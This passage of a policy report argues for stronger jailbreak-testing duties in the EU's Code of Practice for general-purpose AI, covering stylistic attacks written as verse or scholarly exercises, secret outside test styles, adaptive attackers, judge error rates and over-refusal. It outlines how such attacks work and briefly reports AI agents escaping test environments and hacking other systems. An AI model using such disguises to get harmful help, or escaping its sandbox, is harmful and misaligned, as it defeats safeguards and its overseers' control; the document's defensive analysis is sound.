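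Because Model Reports go to the AI Office, the public mostly has to rely on the system cards that developers publish with new models. Cards from 2025 gave little information about jailbreak style. Anthropic used the StrongREJECT benchmark to measure Claude Opus 4's resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI used a similar method for GPT-5, inserting known jailbreaks into prompts from its refusal tests. Neither company's card gave separate results for verse, stories or scholarly exercises. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro reported automated safety scores as changes from an earlier model, so readers couldn't work out an attack success rate from them.

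These cards came out before the poetry study or within days of it, so they don't show how developers responded. All three models are also now old. A company could improve such a score just by blocking familiar templates, and its card wouldn't show this.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to models and have them recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025, including about half of those in the poetry study, have until August 2027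 to comply.

On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, so the first major cases may not concern jailbreaks. Such investigations might examine how the companies evaluate their models, but they wouldn't necessarily settle how varied a jailbreak test has to be.

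The Code's effect will depend largely on whether the AI Office has enough experts to question what developers send it. In July 2025 the chairs of the safety chapter supported a proposal to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier AI developments. Without such staff, the Office could receive a complete and accurate report on a model's resistance to jailbreaks and not notice that every test prompt was written in the same plain style.

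## Which further requirements a code of practice should contain

A developer that tests only plain requests can complete its Model Report truthfully and still leave the AI Office unable to tell how the model responds to disguised ones. Seven further requirements would make that harder. Researchers or testing organisations already recommend most of them in some form, and none requires the Code to name poetry or any other style.

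### Several styles for each systemic risk

Where a developer relies on safeguards to keep a systemic risk acceptable, the Code should require it to test for that risk with prompts in plain wording and in several other styles. The developer should report the gap in attack success rate (ASR) between plain wording and each other style.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a public index that does something similar. It sorts 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks under the Code's four systemic risks. The team varied the wording, register and framing of each item and embedded it in a simulated deployment with documents and an earlier conversation. They left the original versions out of the final scores because models may have seen them in training.

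Across 18 models, safety scores were 14 to 37 points lower when the team counted only a model's worst result on each item instead of the average. That drop is a poor measure of the effect of style. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time at random, whatever the style. Its average score is 90, but the chance that it passes all five altered versions of an item is

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59,

so its worst-case score is 59. It loses 31 points even though no style is harder than another. The Code should therefore ask for a separate gap for each style, with equal numbers of attempts at the plain and rewritten prompts.

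To check compliance, the AI Office would need the success rate and the number of prompts for every combination of risk and style. It should also choose sample prompts from each style, since five random samples could easily miss the unusual styles.

The main objection is that rewriting can change what a request asks for. In a blind check, Emmerson and colleagues found that 83% of sampled rewritings kept the original harm, with the lowest share for harmful manipulation. But testers can discard rewritings that lose the original harm. Even if they kept them all, and the judge marked every answer to that 17% as harmful, the attack success rate would rise by at most 17 points, which is less than the gaps of 35 and 52 points in the verse and humanities studies.

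### Secret styles held by an outside body

A developer that chooses which jailbreak styles to test may choose those its model already handles well. The Code should therefore also require tests by an outside body that keeps its styles secret and regularly replaces them. The third draft suggested something similar for the highest risks, but the final text only protects outside evaluators' prompts from being stored or used in training without permission.

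Gray Swan already turns attacks from its public challenges into new benchmarks, and lets anyone reuse the published results. Its example also shows how hard it is to be fully independent, because it developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes AI models. iAfrica reports that an Nvidia model did worst on the tracker's prompt-injection test, at 94.3%. Gray Swan published this embarrassing result despite the partnership, but the test wasn't one of the 12 developed with Nvidia. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report, could be a starting point for rules on such conflicts.

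The outside body could give the AI Office a sealed copy of its prompts before testing, then send the results to the Office and the developer at the same time. Neither side could then change the test after seeing the score.

Developers might object that they can't challenge a test they aren't allowed to see, even though a secret prompt may be ambiguous or ask for something harmless. To address this, the outside body could let an independent auditor review the current prompts and show developers each style after retiring it.

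### What access outside testers need

The Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term precisely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels and matches them to the standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate".

| Level | Access to the model | Main information provided | Time | Standard in the Code |
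|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and reasoning, a version without refusal training, filters on or off | System prompt, list of safeguards, how well the filters perform | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, the probabilities of output tokens, and the filters' responses | Also detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Also the model's internal states and direct access to the filters | Also filter thresholds, safety training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative methods |

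The levels were designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, but they also suit tests of stylistic attacks. AL1 is enough to measure an attack success rate and to find out whether the model or a filter stopped a harmful poem. AL3 would let testers see whether the model internally represented the poem as harmful. It is also the only level that includes the safety training data. Without that data, an evaluator has to take the developer's word that it never trained the model on a secret style.

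A reasonable rule would require AL1 for routine tests and deeper access when testers need to explain a serious failure. Charnock and colleagues go further and argue that developers could offer AL2 today. Developers have often provided less than AL1. In 2025, for example, outside evaluators had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for only about a week.

Developers have good reasons to be cautious. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and a leaked list of a filter's weaknesses would help attackers. Supervising outside testers also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the developer's servers, giving testers accounts that expire, recording what they do and appointing one person to coordinate the work. Companies in other industries use similar precautions with outside auditors. The suggested precautions would reduce the risk of a leak but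 not remove it, so developers should limit AL3 to a few evaluators with strong security.

### Attackers who adapt, with a stated budget

The Code should also require tests by attackers who learn from the model's answers and continue over several turns. An outside tester who sends each secret poem once imitates only an attacker who gives up after one refusal. Single-turn results can't replace multi-turn tests, because the two often produced widely different scores in Conley and Chang's comparison.

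Timm and colleagues recommend that test suites include multi-turn and multilingual attacks. The Code already expects testers to be as skilled as the relevant attackers, but developers should also have to report the testers' effort and resources, including the attempts and turns allowed per request, the hours worked, the money spent, and the testers' tools and prior knowledge. With full logs, the AI Office could check that 100 attempts didn't all repeat the same idea.

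One objection is that an adaptive test might show only whether the budget was large enough, since Davies reported that a determined expert eventually breaks almost any model. Developers could avoid this problem by reporting the share of requests that succeed after one, ten and 100 attempts. The AI Office could then compare these results with the effort it would expect from a lone criminal or an organised group. It would also need to set minimum budgets, or developers could make their models look strong by stopping tests early.

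### Judges with published error rates

All these success rates depend on the judge that labels the answers, yet the Code mentions checks on labelling only as an example. It should require developers to compare their judges' labels with human labels and to publish, for each jailbreak style, the rates at which judges flag harmless answers and miss harmful ones.

FAR.AI has shown that this is feasible. Five members of its red team labelled 600 answers, and its automated judging agreed with them on 89.0%. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe answers and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. Error rates were much higher in some areas. The judging wrongly flagged 7.6% of the safe answers to chemical requests and missed about a third of the successful jailbreaks in biology.

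Researchers often report a single measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two people agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, their kappa is 0.8. FAR.AI's human labellers had a kappa of 0.80 with one another, and Emmerson and colleagues report values of 0.78 to 0.82 for their model judges. These are good results, but kappa can't be used to correct an ASR because it doesn't separate false alarms from missed jailbreaks. Developers should also report any answers a judge refuses to score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the judges for the index, refused to score 12 sampled answers, and such answers may be among the most harmful.

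Validation takes a lot of work. If the false-alarm rate is about 5%, measuring it to within three points either way requires people to label about

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 203

safe answers, and a developer would have to repeat this for each style. Experts are expensive, and some of the answers are dangerous to circulate. Developers could share the cost by using the same validated judge, and could group similar styles. They should still do some checking of their own, because a judge that works well on one model's answers may do worse on another's.

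### Over-refusal beside attack success

A developer could pass every test above with a model that refuses anything unusual. To measure over-refusal, the Code should require developers to also test a matching set of harmless requests in the same styles and report both results side by side.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends reporting false alarms on harmless prompts alongside results on shared benchmarks. Both numbers should be prominent. On the Fortress leaderboard, for example, Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, ranks models by their risk score and puts the over-refusal score in parentheses, so a model that refused everything could come first.

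The Code could require developers to report the over-refusal rate without setting a limit on it. A developer might object that the AI Act's rules on systemic risk are about danger, not convenience, but the rate is also evidence about safety, since it helps show whether a model recognised the harmful request or just avoided the style. A developer might also argue that customers already punish companies whose models refuse too much. But customers mostly notice refusals of common requests, and few would complain that a model won't analyse a strange theological dispute.

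### Retesting after updates

Test results can quickly go out of date when a developer changes the model. Timm and colleagues found ten expert-guided universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, however, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. A developer that retested only the weakness it had tried to fix would have missed this.

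The Code should require a short test after any change that could materially affect the safeguards, including changes to filters, system prompts and default reasoning settings. It should also require developers to run this test before claiming the exemption for similar models, which currently requires no such test.

GovAI recommends that developers explain how they reassess safeguards after new findings, and that they report results for each major way they offer a model. The same model may have strict filters in a public chatbot and weaker ones for approved researchers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that evaluations have covered these trusted-access programmes less consistently than ordinary public release.

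Developers could keep a dated log of changes and test results to show compliance. They would probably object that constant retesting delays improvements, including urgent security fixes. An automated test would be enough for small changes. A developer could release an urgent fix first and test it within a few days. A new model should go through the full set of tests before release.

### FAR.AI's floor of known attacks

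FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a detailed proposal published in July 2026, calls for developers to have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of the attacks it lists can reliably get usable help with weapons or cyber attacks.

Version 1.0 uses the 67 techniques from FAR.AI's toolkit, alone and in combination. The full test has 360 harmful requests. Half come from the expert-reviewed DeepHarm set, and the other half are less technical and have an obvious harmful purpose. An answer counts as a success only if it complies with the request, stays relevant to it, and contains at least half of the harmful details on a list written for that request.

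A model that fails lacks protections other developers already have, though passing doesn't certify that a model is secure. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and their successors, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had no universal jailbreaks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had many, but their developers have since released newer models, so those results may no longer describe their current safeguards.

FAR.AI recommends several layers of defence. Developers can monitor a model's reasoning and internal states, filter both prompts and answers, and train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's. A company would struggle to argue that its safeguards are state of the art if they fail against attacks that competitors routinely stop. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also proposes using the standard as a condition for public-sector purchases and to decide which models need closer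 testing.

The AI Office or an outside evaluator could check compliance directly, since FAR.AI offers an unredacted version of its report to government bodies and established security researchers. But three changes would make the standard more suitable for a code.

The 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak should account for judge errors. Judges miss 23.6% of successful answers on average, so an attack that always worked would have a measured success rate of about 76%. In biology, where the miss rate is higher, its measured rate would be about 67%, too low to count as universal. The judges can't miss that many answers from every attack, because FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3. Even so, the lack of any on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence than it appears. Developers should also report the highest success rate in each domain, so that an attack just under the threshold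 still appears in the results.

The standard should also include more jailbreak styles. It excludes adaptive attacks but allows rewrites that a language model produces in a single step, so FAR.AI could add the automated verse and humanities attacks without changing its method.

The standard doesn't cover harmful manipulation or loss of control. A minimum standard for these risks would need different tests, because testers can't assess them just by checking answers for dangerous technical details.

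Some developers might treat a minimum as a target and do nothing more, so the code should keep the other six requirements too. The minimum is still worth including because, in July 2026, two of the four leading models FAR.AI tested hadn't reached it.

### The UK's code on AI cyber security

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary, but it covers organisations that build or use AI systems of any size. Its 13 principles mainly deal with protecting those systems from attack, for example by securing training data, not with preventing people from using a model to make weapons. It therefore can't replace the EU Code, but some of its provisions are worth copying.

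The UK code separates requirements from recommendations more clearly than the EU Code does, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers and operators shall design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, and shall rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Using independent security testers is only a recommendation.

Developers also have to tell companies that operate their systems about security threats the developers can't fix, and publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Both duties would help in dealing with stylistic attacks. A bank that builds a service on a model should know if the model readily answers harmful requests written in bureaucratic prose. A public reporting policy could help researchers whom the EU Code doesn't clearly protect.

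The UK code sets no pass mark and does not require testing several jailbreak styles or reporting over-refusal. The government supplemented it with an implementation guide and planned to submit both to the European standards body ETSI, then update them to match the resulting international standard.

### Objections to more detailed requirements

A general duty to test several jailbreak styles would hold up better between reviews of a code than a list of styles, because detailed rules go out of date. Scale AI's varied set of human-written attacks, for example, is already retired. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, the chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases.

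Developers will also train their models to pass the tests. That is partly the aim of requiring a minimum set of known attacks, because such training makes models safer against common jailbreaks. The secret styles and matching harmless prompts would show whether a model had learnt only to recognise the test.

Publishing results can help attackers even if the prompts are withheld, because the words "rewrite it as a poem" are enough for someone to try the attack. FAR.AI gave companies its full findings before publication and removed operational details from the public version. Developers and evaluators could do the same, and delay naming a new style until companies have had time to respond. They shouldn't keep the style secret indefinitely, since other developers need to know what to defend against.

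The burden on small providers is harder to judge. The chairs expected the systemic-risk rules to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the computing threshold. Automated tests are fairly cheap. At FAR.AI's average costs, 1,000 random attacks require about $3,700 in model calls on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human testers, expert labelling and secure facilities would cost much more. The Code already allows simpler compliance for smaller companies, and shared tests would reduce costs further. But a small company shouldn't be exempt from the minimum requirements if its model could help someone make a biological weapon, since the danger doesn't depend on the company's size.

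Some developers rely less on refusals than on filters or limits on who can use a model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to selected partners at first, and Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes staged and vetted access as a suitable way to reduce risk under the Code. Testers should examine the safeguards each developer relies on. A filter, like a model, needs testing against several jailbreak styles. If the main protection is vetting, testers should try to get access with a false identity or a stolen account, and a few successful jailbreaks written as poems would matter less. A developer that later opens the model to the public would have to test its refusals and filters again.

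A company might also argue that its weak safeguards add little risk because attackers can use a competitor's model. The AI Office lets companies rely on such "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German report on a July 2026 meeting with the Code's signatories.

### What belongs in the code, a standard or guidance

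The Code should contain duties that will still make sense after current attacks stop working. A technical standard can define how to measure compliance, so that results from different laboratories are comparable. Guidance can cover details that change from year to year.

| Subject | Duty in the Code | Method in a standard | Details in guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styles | Test each relevant risk in several styles and report the gaps | How to pair prompts and check their meaning | Kinds of style to include now |
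| Secret tests | Use an outside body with renewed styles | Rules on independence, storage and sampling | How often to replace styles |
| Adaptive attacks | Match realistic attackers and state the budget | How to count attempts, turns and hours | Minimum budgets for each risk |
| Judges | Validate them and publish their errors | Sample sizes and error measures | Known problems with current judges |
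| Over-refusal | Report it beside attack success | How to match harmless and harmful prompts | Examples for new styles |
| Updates | Retest after material changes | Design of a short retest | Changes that count as material |
| Floor | Withstand readily available attacks | How to combine and score attacks | Current attacks and pass mark |

A common standard would also save companies from preparing different evidence for each country. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that firms around the world will adopt European methods if that costs less than maintaining separate ones. The methods therefore need to be clear enough for a regulator in one country to interpret results from an evaluator in another. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* and the Frontier Model Forum's draft jailbreak ratings could both contribute to this standard. But standards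 bodies often take years to agree, so a standard is a poor place for a list of current attacks.

The European Commission has begun to publish the right kind of guidance. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's rules on who within a company is responsible for managing risk. It analyses the legal text, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist. A similar report on adversarial testing could explain what "sufficiently robust" means when a model refuses a plain request but answers the same request written as a poem.

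The AI Office can use guidance to interpret the Code's existing duties but not to add new ones. It could reasonably explain that valid tests of safeguards need several jailbreak styles, realistic attackers and judges with known error rates. It could also treat failure against widely available attacks as evidence that a developer's safeguards aren't robust enough. A mandatory floor, compulsory secret tests and a narrower exemption for similar models would require changes to the Code itself. The first opportunity to make those changes would be in mid-2027, on the two-year schedule the chairs suggested.
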